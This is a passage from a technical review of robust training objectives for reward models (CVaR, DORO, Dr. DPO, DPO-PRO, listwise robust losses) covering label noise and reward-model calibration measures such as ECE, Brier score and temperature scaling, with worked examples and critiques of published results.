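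Agreement was 73.9 per cent when the first preference was strong and 58.6 per cent when it was slight. These percentages match 34 of 46 and 17 of 29 comparisons, which are small enough samples that the difference could be chance, though close calls are probably less repeatable than clear ones.

### What ends up in the tail

Suppose a quarter of the labels in a set of 1,000 comparisons go against the majority, and a reward model ranks every comparison as the majority would. Only the 250 minority labels then have negative margins and losses above 0.69, so their losses are the highest in the set. CVaR at α = 0.2 trains on the 200 comparisons with the highest losses, so every gradient lowers the score of an answer that most people prefer.

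As in the earlier example with 80 per cent agreement, training ends with no preference at all, not with a reversed ranking.

An imperfect model's tail contains a mixture of its own errors and wrong labels. If 20 per cent of labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors, the mixture changes as the model improves:

| Comparisons the model ranks as the majority would | Misranked because the model is wrong | Misranked because the label is wrong | Wrong labels among misranked comparisons |
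|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 14% | 37% |
| 85% | 12% | 17% | 59% |
| 95% | 4% | 19% | 83% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |

Extra weight on high losses is therefore most useful early in training and becomes more harmful as the model improves. Mandal and colleagues' average-loss models ranked about 76 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly. If a fifth of the labels on those comparisons were wrong, the models would agree with the majority 93 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent of their apparent errors would be due to wrong labels.

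### DORO: discard the worst, then emphasise the rest

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether outliers explain the poor results of robust training. The experiment trained small neural networks on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend within two years. With CVaR and χ² objectives, test accuracy was lower than with average-loss training and jumped up and down between epochs. The robust losses fell steadily on both training and test data, so the optimiser was working correctly.

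Zhai and colleagues then trained a network to minimise the average loss and removed the 200 examples with the highest loss. They did this five times, with a new network each time, and removed 1,000 examples in total. On the remaining data, both robust methods were accurate and stable. When the researchers flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random, average-loss training was hardly affected, but the robust methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

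The flipping experiment is stronger evidence because it changes only the labels. The removal experiment deletes a fifth of the data, which may include many people whose behaviour was correctly recorded but hard to predict.

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), adds one step to the minibatch method described earlier. In each batch, it discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses, rounding the number discarded down to a whole number, and computes the CVaR or χ² loss on the rest.

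In the earlier example with ten comparisons, setting ε = 0.1 removes the comparison with margin −3 and loss 3.05. CVaR at α = 0.2 then puts 56 per cent of the weight on the comparison with margin −0.5 and 44 per cent on the one with margin 0.5. The objective falls from 2.01 to 0.75.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* connects DORO and CVaR by treating both as ways of deleting part of the data and considering what could remain. CVaR deletes the examples with the lowest losses in case future data lacks them, whereas DORO first deletes those with the highest losses because they might be mistakes.

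#### Results

Zhai and colleagues also tested DORO on CelebA (face photographs) and CivilComments (online comments). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Objective | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 69.3 | 68.8 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
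| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| χ² | 67.9 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| χ² with DORO | 69.6 | 69.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

Discarding raises worst-group accuracy in every case, most clearly for CVaR on CelebA. On CivilComments, the 95 per cent intervals with and without DORO overlap. In the paper's results for the χ² objective on CelebA, DORO lowers average accuracy from 83.9 to 82.2 per cent, although the paper states that DORO improves both average and worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Average-loss training reaches an average accuracy of 95.0 per cent on CelebA, so the gain for the worst group comes with a large loss of average accuracy, with or without DORO.

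Training also becomes steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs falls from 11.5 to 4.0 points for CVaR, while for average-loss training it is 0.7 points.

#### Choosing the discard fraction

In theory, ε should be at least as large as the true share of outliers, but nobody knows that share. Zhai and colleagues searched over a grid of values for α and ε and kept the pair with the best worst-group accuracy. They also used worst-group validation accuracy to choose which epoch's model to keep. This requires group labels on the validation data, though training does not need them. They tried choosing models by the lowest CVaR or DORO loss, but found neither satisfactory.

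On CelebA, the best ε was 0.005, and Zhai and colleagues conjecture that the true noise level is close to that. Preference data probably need a much larger ε. With 20 to 25 per cent of labels disagreeing with the majority, an ε set to match that rate would discard most misranked comparisons, including those where the label is right and the model is wrong. The tail would then consist mostly of comparisons with margins near zero.

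The theory gives little reassurance at this noise level. One theorem bounds the worst group's loss by the larger of two terms, three times the DORO loss and

(3σ/α) · √( ε / (1 − ε) )

where σ² is an upper limit on the mean squared loss. For α = 0.2 and ε = 0.005, the second term is 1.1σ. For ε = 0.25 it is 8.7σ, although the mean loss of a group that makes up a fifth of the data can never exceed 2.2σ.

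Small batches cause a different problem, because the number of comparisons to discard rounds down to a whole number. With 16 comparisons per batch, as on each GPU in Mandal and colleagues' experiment, any ε below 1/16 discards none.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a milder robust method, because that method can still give too much weight to batches with many outliers and destabilise training. In *Contextures*, a thesis that recounts the DORO work, Zhai (2025) concludes that reweighting samples usually does not work as expected under distribution shift.

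### Two opposite meanings of "robust"

Methods that protect against distribution shift give high-loss comparisons more weight, in case they become more common, while methods that protect against wrong labels give them less, in case they are mislabeled. Papers call both kinds of method "distributionally robust", so readers can't tell from the name alone how a method treats the hardest comparisons.

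Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced, is a case in point. Its loss is

−β′ · log( mean of exp(−loss / β′) )

where β′ is a positive setting. Each comparison's weight is proportional to exp(−loss / β′), so it falls as the loss rises. At β′ = 1, the weight is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The KL objective at temperature 1 has weights proportional to the inverse of that probability. For some of the ten comparisons in the earlier example, the weights are:

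| Margin | Average loss | KL, protection against shift | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| **Value of the objective** | 0.55 | 1.21 | 0.33 |

Dr. DPO's formula selects the distribution near the training data that gives the highest log-likelihood, which is the best case, although Wu and colleagues describe the objective as optimising against the worst case. Because the ambiguity set includes the training distribution, a worst-case loss can never be lower than the average loss, whereas Dr. DPO's loss can never be higher. In the paper's toy example, two comparisons have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and nearly all the weight goes to the first. A worst-case objective would favour the second.

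The two kinds of weighting also have opposite effects on confidence. When 80 per cent of people prefer an answer, average-loss training gives a margin of 1.39. The KL objective at temperature 1 halves it to 0.69, while Dr. DPO at β′ = 2 doubles it to 2.77. At β′ = 1, the default Wu and colleagues recommend, no finite margin is optimal, so training keeps pushing the model towards certainty.

#### Results with flipped labels

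Wu and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's preference data and flipped a share of the training labels at random. They report the accuracy of the implicit reward as a percentage. The rDPO method corrects the DPO loss for an assumed flip rate.

| Flipped labels | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
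| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO leads by 2.6 points with the original labels and by 2.9 to 4.1 points with added noise, so most of its advantage is present before anyone flips a label. Wu and colleagues attribute the 2.6-point lead to errors already in the data. That is plausible given how often annotators disagree, but a general improvement in training could also explain it.

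GPT-4 also compared the policy's answers with the dataset's preferred ones. Dr. DPO's win rate was 56.7 per cent after training on the original labels and 61.7 per cent after training with 40 per cent of them flipped. More noise should not produce better answers, so these win rates probably have an error of several points.

### Letting only the preference probabilities vary

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the prompts and answers fixed and treat only the preferences as uncertain. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of the share of people who prefer an answer. For each comparison separately, the true share p may be anything that satisfies

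(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q · (1 − q)

The worst case moves p against the model's current preference by √(ρ·q·(1 − q)), up to the limits of 0 and 1. This amounts to the DPO loss plus a penalty on the size of the margin, and the penalty is large when people are divided. The best probability for the model to assign follows from q and ρ:

| Estimated share q | ρ = 0.008 | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
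| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

With DPO-PRO, as with the label-flip penalty, contested comparisons lose their ranking first. But DPO-PRO doesn't penalize unanimous labels, so it is identical to DPO on a dataset with one label per comparison. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing such labels with values slightly below 1 if more protection is needed.

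Otherwise the method needs repeated votes or probabilities from a judge model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts votes into shares by counting a tie as half a vote for each side, so three votes for an answer, one tie and one vote against give q = 0.7. With few votes, this share is only a rough estimate. When 80 per cent of people prefer an answer, three annotators are unanimous 52 per cent of the time, and DPO-PRO then treats the label as certain.

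#### Results with weakened and reversed preferences

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on UltraFeedback prompts, with preference probabilities from a reward model. They mixed each probability with its opposite at a flip rate of 0, 0.3 or 0.6. Each cell gives the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, first according to a reward model and then according to GPT-4o mini.

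| Method | No flips | Flip rate 0.3 | Flip rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3 / 41.7 | 27.7 / 33.3 | 23.2 / 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

At a flip rate of 0.3, Dr. DPO ranks first under both judges, and every version of DPO-PRO ranks below ordinary DPO. This contradicts the paper's claim that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at all noise levels when the reward model is the judge.

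DPO-PRO leads at a flip rate of 0.6, but that rate reverses every majority, so an answer that 90 per cent of people prefer has a share of only 42 per cent in the training data. All the training shares lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and at ρ = 0.1 the best margin for any share in that range is zero. DPO-PRO does better there because it learns less from misleading data, and stopping training early would also reduce how much the model learns from that data.

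In a second experiment, a language model designed reward functions for a maternal health programme in which health workers can make a limited number of calls. Without added noise, the win rate was 55.0 per cent for DPO, 40.0 for Dr. DPO and 35.3 for DPO-PRO. At a flip rate of 0.3, the win rates were 45.0, 54.8 and 63.9 per cent respectively. DPO-PRO therefore did much worse than DPO on clean data and much better on noisy data. But its own win rate nearly doubled when the labels got worse, which is hard to explain unless the evaluation was unreliable. The later version, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2026), still describes the improvement under noise as consistent.

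### Wrong rankings of four answers

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* applies the same idea to rankings. It keeps each list of answers fixed and lets the recorded ranking be wrong with probability up to ρ:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) · (loss on the recorded ranking) + ρ · (loss on the worst ranking)

The worst ranking puts the answers in the reverse of the model's own order, so finding it only requires sorting the scores.

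The experiments use UltraFeedback, with four answers per prompt, and corrupt the training rankings in two ways. Near-tie noise swaps the two neighbouring answers with the closest ratings, and top-rank noise moves a worse answer to first place. The test rankings stay clean. The table gives Kendall's τ for Qwen3-8B. A difference of 0.02 in τ equals one percentage point of pairwise accuracy. The "TV-robust DPO" column shows Mandal and colleagues' total variation method at ρ = 0.1.

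| Training rankings | DPO | TV-robust DPO | Listwise | Robust listwise, ρ = 0.05 | Robust listwise, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie noise in 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie noise in all | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Top-rank noise in 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Top-rank noise in all | 0.039 | −0.056 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

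The two DPO columns show the effect of reweighting under label noise. Putting extra weight on high losses helps when the errors swap similar answers, but hurts when they put a worse answer first. In the last row, it lowers pairwise accuracy by 4.8 points and leaves the model below chance. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B also does 0.6 to 0.8 points worse with reweighting at both levels of top-rank noise.

At a radius of ρ = 0.05, the robust listwise loss scores 0.8 points lower than the ordinary listwise loss on clean rankings and 0.3 to 2.2 points higher on noisy ones. At ρ = 0.1, it does worse than the ordinary loss in all five rows, and in four of five for the smaller model. The gain therefore depends on choosing the radius well, and the published differences have no error bars.

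In online training, where a reward model ranks the policy's own answers, the 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the dataset's answers, with GPT-4 as the judge, was 28.9 per cent at ρ = 0.05 and 23.8 per cent without the robust term. Most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 prompts. That would be too few to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

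### Can a hard comparison be told from a wrong one?

The loss alone cannot distinguish a hard comparison from a mislabeled one. A correct label on a difficult mathematics problem and a mistaken label on an easy question can both have a margin of −2 and a loss of 2.13, so telling them apart requires information from outside the comparison.

**Repeated annotation.** Collecting more votes per comparison quickly corrects slips on clear questions. If each annotator sides with the majority of the population 80 per cent of the time, the majority of five votes is right in 94 per cent of cases. With 60 per cent agreement, the majority of five is right only 68 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 65 votes. Developers could save money by collecting new votes only for comparisons where the model disagrees with the label. In the example where the model agrees with the majority 85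 per cent of the time, these comparisons make up 29 per cent of the data and contain 85 per cent of the wrong labels.

In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three language models compared corrections of ungrammatical text. Where people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it in 77.4 per cent of cases when the models were unanimous and 57.9 per cent when they were split. These percentages fit 24 of 31 and 11 of 19 comparisons, so few that the difference is uncertain.

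Models can also make the same mistakes. *TaP* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other on more than 90 per cent of comparisons, well above the agreement between people, so three matching votes from models are weaker evidence than three independent votes. Keeping only unanimous comparisons also removes difficult, correctly labelled ones, which training for robustness to distribution shift is meant to emphasise.

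To distinguish difficult comparisons from mislabelled ones, a developer could split the data in half, train a model on each half and record its losses on the other. If a difficult kind of comparison is common enough, each model can learn it from its own half, and its losses on such comparisons in the other half should fall during training. Isolated wrong labels should keep high losses, because nothing in the half used for training supports them. Losses on the training data are less useful, since a network can memorise a wrong label it sees repeatedly.

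This test would fail for correct preferences that are too rare for either half to contain enough examples. It would also miss errors that annotators share. If most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model learns that preference and its losses on those comparisons are low, so discarding or reweighting high-loss comparisons doesn't correct the error.

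## Are reward models calibrated, and does robust training help?

Reward models trained with the ordinary loss are often overconfident. In the one detailed test under distribution shift, errors were largest when the answers were unfamiliar. Robust training should lower a model's confidence, which might correct the overconfidence, but nobody seems to have published a measurement. Dividing every margin by the same number greater than 1 after training also lowers confidence, without changing any rankings.

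### Calibration for comparisons

A reward model is calibrated if people choose the first answer in 80 per cent of the comparisons where the model gives it a probability of 0.8, and likewise for every other probability. One comparison with one label can't show whether 0.8 was right, so calibration has to be measured over a group of comparisons.

The right probability also depends on what the labels record. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators prefer one of two answers. If the test set records one annotator's vote per comparison, the right probability for that answer is 0.8. If it records the majority's choice, that answer always wins, so a model that gives it 0.8 looks underconfident. Many RewardBench labels are closer to majority choices, because they distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one. A model can therefore be calibrated on individual votes and miscalibrated on RewardBench, or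 the reverse.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by their probability, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

ECE = Σ over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) · | mean predicted probability − observed frequency |

Preference datasets usually store the preferred answer first, which breaks this calculation. If a program compares the model's probability for the first answer with how often that answer wins, the observed frequency is 100 per cent in every bin, so only a model that gave every preferred answer a probability of 1 would have an ECE of zero.

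Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out this problem in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* and fix it by entering each comparison twice, once in each order. If the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.9, the entries are 0.9 with outcome 1 and 0.1 with outcome 0. If it gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1, the entries are 0.1 with outcome 1 and 0.9 with outcome 0. The bin around 0.9 then includes the model's confident mistakes as well as its successes.

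An older method gives the same ECE. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) takes the higher of the two probabilities as the model's confidence and compares it with accuracy. This confidence is never below 0.5, so only the upper five of ten bins contain anything. In the symmetric version, the lower five bins mirror the upper five.

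Here is an invented test set of 1,000 comparisons:

| Mean confidence | Comparisons | Ranked correctly | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 55% | 0 |
| 0.65 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 5 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 136 | 68% | 7 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 10 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 174 | 87% | 8 |

Each bin holds a fifth of the comparisons, so the ECE is (0 + 5 + 7 + 10 + 8) / 5 = 6 per cent. Because no bin is underconfident, the ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, 75 − 69. If the preferred answer always came first, the same predictions would give an ECE of 37 per cent, and even a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would get 34 per cent.

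### Why ECE needs company

A model that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 is useless, but its symmetric ECE is exactly zero because each comparison is counted in both orders, so each answer wins half the time. The Brier score and log loss distinguish such a model from one that predicts well. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Log loss is the mean Bradley–Terry loss on the test comparisons. Both have their lowest expected value when the model predicts the true probability, and neither requires bins or depends on the order of the two answers.

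| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented model | 69% | 6% | 0.206 | 0.607 |
| The same model with each confidence corrected to its bin's accuracy | 69% | 0% | 0.201 | 0.587 |
| Always 0.5 | none | 0% | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The Brier score and log loss fall when calibration improves, but they also fall when a model better separates clear comparisons from doubtful ones, so the constant prediction comes last on both. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab (2026) use them as the main measures in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* and treat ECE as secondary.

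ECE is also biased upwards in finite samples, because chance gaps in the bins never cancel out. On 1,000 comparisons spread evenly over the five bins above, a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of about 2 per cent. A difference of about one percentage point between models on a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

### An early baseline under shift

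LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, built on the language model DeBERTa. The test comparisons came from Summarize From Feedback, a dataset of human preferences between summaries that was also part of the model's training data. To create a distribution shift, they machine-translated the prompts, the answers or both from English into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time. The table gives means and standard deviations over the three languages. Its last column shows the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the mean confidence if no bin is underconfident.

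| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.53 | 86.8 |
| Translated | English | 70.29 ± 0.08 | 10.8 ± 0.21 | 81.1 |
| English | Translated | 65.69 ± 0.52 | 20.03 ± 0.56 | 85.7 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44 ± 0.73 | 19.8 ± 0.54 | 84.2 |

The model was poorly calibrated even on familiar data. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and ECE by 3.7 points. The paper calls this improvement in calibration very slight, although it removes a quarter of the error. Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and raised ECE by 5.5 points. If the last column is right, confidence fell by about 6 points when the prompts were translated but by only 1 point when the answers were, even though accuracy fell more. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the translation itself, since a clumsy translation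 can blur the difference between a good summary and a slightly worse one while the label stays the same.

In a second test, LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift by inserting, deleting or replacing words at random with rising probability, repeating each setting ten times. Changes to the prompts again had little effect on calibration, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than expected, so the model seems to score summaries largely without using the text they summarise.

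As more words in the answers were changed, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the ECE rose. At higher rates of change, confidence fell quickly too, and the ECE ended below its value on the original data. This low ECE is no reason to trust the model on such answers, because it only means that confidence and accuracy have both fallen. Once most words are random, the original preference may no longer apply, as LeVine and colleagues acknowledge. The translations behaved like answers with about 15 per cent of their words changed. Moderate shifts, where the answers still made sense but the ECE was higher, were more dangerous.

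LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect shifted comparisons from the scores alone, with a quantity called the energy score:

energy = −log( exp(score of answer 1) + exp(score of answer 2) )

The energy is high when both scores are low. A randomly chosen comparison with translated answers had a higher energy than a randomly chosen original one 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The figure was 63 per cent for translated prompts and 77 per cent when both were translated. A developer could use high energy as a warning that the model's confidence is unreliable, but the energy depends on the overall level of the scores. The Bradley–Terry loss does not fix that level, so another reward model with identical margins could have quite different energies.

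### Measurements since 2023

Shen and colleagues found that worse labels can improve calibration. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, flipping 30 per cent of the training labels lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 18.3 to 8.6 per cent. Random flips shrink the reward margins that best fit the data, which makes an overconfident model less confident. In-distribution accuracy on UltraFeedback stayed at 93 to 95 per cent of its peak, depending on the underlying language model. If half the labels were flipped at random, they would carry no information, and the ECE would approach zero.

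*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four kinds of reward model that also estimate their own uncertainty, including ensembles, which average several models' scores. It enters each comparison in both orders, as Shen and colleagues recommend. The ECE on RewardBench was mostly below 10 per cent without flipping any labels, including for models trained on UltraFeedback. One likely reason is that only settings with an ECE of at most 5 per cent on UltraFeedback validation data could be selected. The comparison with Shen and colleagues is loose, because the models and the weighting of RewardBench's categories differ, but it suggests that ordinary tuning can remove much of the calibration error. Small models gave many probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident in the rest. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns from larger models to greater overconfidence.

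Two other recent papers report low figures that measure something else. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model assigns each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The reported ECE measures calibration on three tiers (bad, normal and good) rather than on the choice between two answers. On RewardBench it was 26.7 per cent for the underlying 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 10.6 per cent after preference training, and 5.2 per cent after training that also used tier labels. The tier labels raised tier accuracy from 81.0 to 90.9 per cent but lowered pairwise accuracy from 91.3 to 88.9 per cent.

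Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on users' reactions in real conversations, such as complaints and corrections. They report an ECE of 2.8 per cent on RM-Bench's style-matched comparisons, compared with 8.8 per cent for ArmoRM. Before measuring ECE, they turned margins into confidences with Platt scaling, σ(a · margin + b), and fitted a and b on half of the test set. The result shows how well the margins track accuracy once labels from the test distribution are available, but not how good the probabilities are without such labels. If the other half contains about 650 independent comparisons, 2.8 per cent is close to the smallest ECE that the test could distinguish from zero.

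| Source | Predicted probability | Compared with | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVine and colleagues | Higher of the two Bradley–Terry probabilities | Accuracy | 14.5% on familiar data |
| Shen and colleagues | Bradley–Terry probability, both orders | Share of wins | 18.3% on RewardBench |
| *RewardUQ* | Bradley–Terry probability, both orders | Share of wins | Mostly below 10% on RewardBench |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Probability of a quality tier | Tier labels | 5.2% on RewardBench |
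| Peng and colleagues | Margin after Platt scaling on test data | Accuracy | 2.8% on RM-Bench |

Only the first three rows measure the probabilities that a reward model implies by itself, and those rows use different models and test data, so differences down the column are not evidence of progress.

### What robust training should do

None of these models used a distributionally robust loss. Nobody seems to have published the ECE of a reward model trained with DRO or CVaR, in or out of distribution, and Mandal and colleagues report only accuracy. What follows is therefore a prediction.

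Robust objectives lower a reward model's confidence. In the earlier case, where 80 per cent of people prefer one answer, total variation at ρ = 0.1 reduces the implied probability to 0.70. In distribution, this raises the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model from zero to 10 per cent. In a new population where only 60 per cent agree, it reduces the error from 20 points to 10. At 75 per cent agreement, both models are off by 5 points in opposite directions, and above that the robust model is worse. If a model starts out calibrated, robust training therefore improves its calibration on new data only when those data are sufficiently less predictable than the old.

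A model that starts out overconfident could become better calibrated on both in-distribution and shifted data, at least at small radii. As ρ grows, its in-distribution ECE should fall, then rise once the model becomes underconfident. ECE on shifted data should reach its minimum at a larger radius, because there is more overconfidence to remove.

ECE could be badly misleading at very large radii. Mandal and colleagues' Gemma reward models averaged 46.4 per cent on RewardBench at ρ = 1.0. If their margins had shrunk almost to zero, their confidence would be about 50 per cent and their ECE only about 4 per cent, lower than that of most working reward models.

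Reweighting might not correct overconfidence that comes from fitting the training labels too closely, because it has little effect once the losses are close to zero. The label-flip penalty in Jian and Yang's TPO, which bounds the best margin, should still work in that case.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training. It divides every margin by one positive number T:

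P(preferred answer wins) = σ(margin / T)

A developer picks the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out comparisons, which takes seconds and requires no retraining. With T = 2, a probability of 0.88 becomes 0.73. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change accuracy or best-of-several selection, and it can't repair a wrong ranking.

Temperature scaling is also the natural form of Platt scaling for comparisons. A nonzero constant b in Platt scaling would give two identical answers a probability other than one half, and the probabilities for the two orders of a comparison would no longer sum to 1. Setting b to zero leaves only the multiplier a, which equals 1/T.

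In theory, training a flexible model with the robust KL objective at a fixed temperature τ multiplies every average-loss margin by τ/(1 + τ), which is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1 + 1/τ. But τ must be chosen before training, and trying another value means retraining the model. Because a real network has limited capacity, the KL objective may also make its rankings better or worse, and only an improvement could justify the extra training.

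#### A rough calculation on the translated summaries

How far would a temperature chosen on familiar data carry over to shifted data? LeVine and colleagues' results allow an estimate, if every comparison in a row has that row's implied mean confidence. Matching confidence to accuracy on the English data takes T = 1.97. Applying the same T to the other rows gives:

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Remaining gap |
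|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 86.8 | 72.3 | 0 |
| Translated | English | 70.3 | 81.1 | 67.7 | −2.6 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 85.7 | 71.3 | +5.6 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 84.2 | 70.1 | +5.7 |

Calibration error on translated answers falls from 20 points to about 6, even though the temperature came from English data only. The true ECE would be somewhat different, because real confidences vary within each row, but the estimate still gives robust training a baseline to beat. Robust training that cut the error under shift from 20 points to 10 would be a large improvement over the raw model but would still leave more error than the temperature-scaled one.

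#### When shrinking loses information

Training with total variation or CVaR caps confidence instead of shrinking all margins in proportion, so comparisons with different levels of agreement can end up with the same probability. In the earlier mixture of clear comparisons, with 95 per cent agreement, and contested ones, with 60 per cent, total variation at ρ = 0.2 gives both kinds a probability of 0.58. Rescaling after training with a temperature below 1 could raise both to 0.775, their average level of agreement, and the ECE would be zero. But the Brier score would be 0.174, compared with 0.144 for average-loss training, because no single temperature can give the two kinds different probabilities again.

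### Does recalibration survive a change of domain?

Afrin and Shihab tested this for language models that act as judges. Each judge outputs a probability that a single answer is correct, which differs from scoring comparisons. They tested thirteen judges in eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarisation, with 40 items per domain. They fitted a correction in one domain and applied it in another, for 1,176 combinations.

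The uncorrected probabilities were often very poor. Across the 448 main transfers, which used open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the mean Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 obtained by always predicting 0.5. Platt scaling fitted in the original domain had a harm rate of 34 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain.

These two figures differ in both the method and the source of the labels, so comparing them doesn't show how much new labels help. Platt scaling has a second parameter, which can carry over the old domain's rate of correct answers. When each comparison is entered in both orders, the base rate is always one half and that parameter isn't needed, so recalibration may transfer better for reward models than it did for these judges. Each transfer was tested on only 24 items.

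A drop in accuracy was only a weak sign that recalibration had failed. The correlation between the two was 0.25 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab prove that two new domains can have the same distribution of scores and the same drop in accuracy while the transferred correction is perfect in one and off by 50 points in the other. They also derive a test that certifies a failed transfer. It rarely raises a false alarm, but its power was only 13 per cent with 1,024 labels.

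Another of their theorems shows that, without assumptions about how the labels may change, no method that sees only unlabelled data from the new domain can guarantee calibration there. For example, two new populations could send the same prompts, receive the same answers and prefer opposite ones. Any probability that a model assigns would then be at least 50 points off for one of them. In robust training, an ambiguity set is one way to make the missing assumption, and the resulting probabilities are only as reliable as that assumption. A few labelled comparisons from the new source replace part of it with evidence, but 16 of them can correct only gross overconfidence, because their standard error is about 12 points at an accuracy near 66 per cent.

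### The missing measurement

A test of the prediction would need little new work, since ECE, Brier score and log loss all follow from the margins that researchers already compute for accuracy. It would compare average-loss training with total variation, χ² and CVaR at several radii or tail fractions, with about five runs each, and would measure four things on both familiar and shifted comparisons:

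- accuracy
- the symmetric ECE
- the Brier score and log loss
- mean confidence minus accuracy, which shows the direction of the error as ECE does not.

This last difference should fall as the radius grows and turn negative on familiar data first. That prediction would be wrong if robust models were still as confident as average-loss models, which might happen after several passes through the training data.

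Collecting several votes per test comparison would help separate real disagreement from the model's errors. The test sets should also be large, because even a perfectly calibrated model like the one in the invented example would have an average ECE of about 1.3 per cent on 3,000 comparisons.

A comparison of robust and ordinary reward models should report each model's log loss on shifted data twice, once with raw margins and once after dividing the margins by a temperature fitted on in-distribution validation data. If the robust model has the lower loss both times, its advantage comes from more than rescaling. If the advantage disappears after temperature scaling, robust training changed little except the model's confidence, and ordinary training followed by temperature scaling would have worked as well.

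## Do robust reward models train better policies?

There is little evidence that robust reward models train better policies. In Mandal and colleagues' PPO runs with Gemma, training the reward model robustly made little difference to the policies. Other methods keep the reward model's training the same and make policy training more conservative about its scores. Some of these have raised policies' lowest scores, but mostly in experiments that used small models and judged the policies with other reward models.

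### Why accuracy on fixed comparisons can mislead

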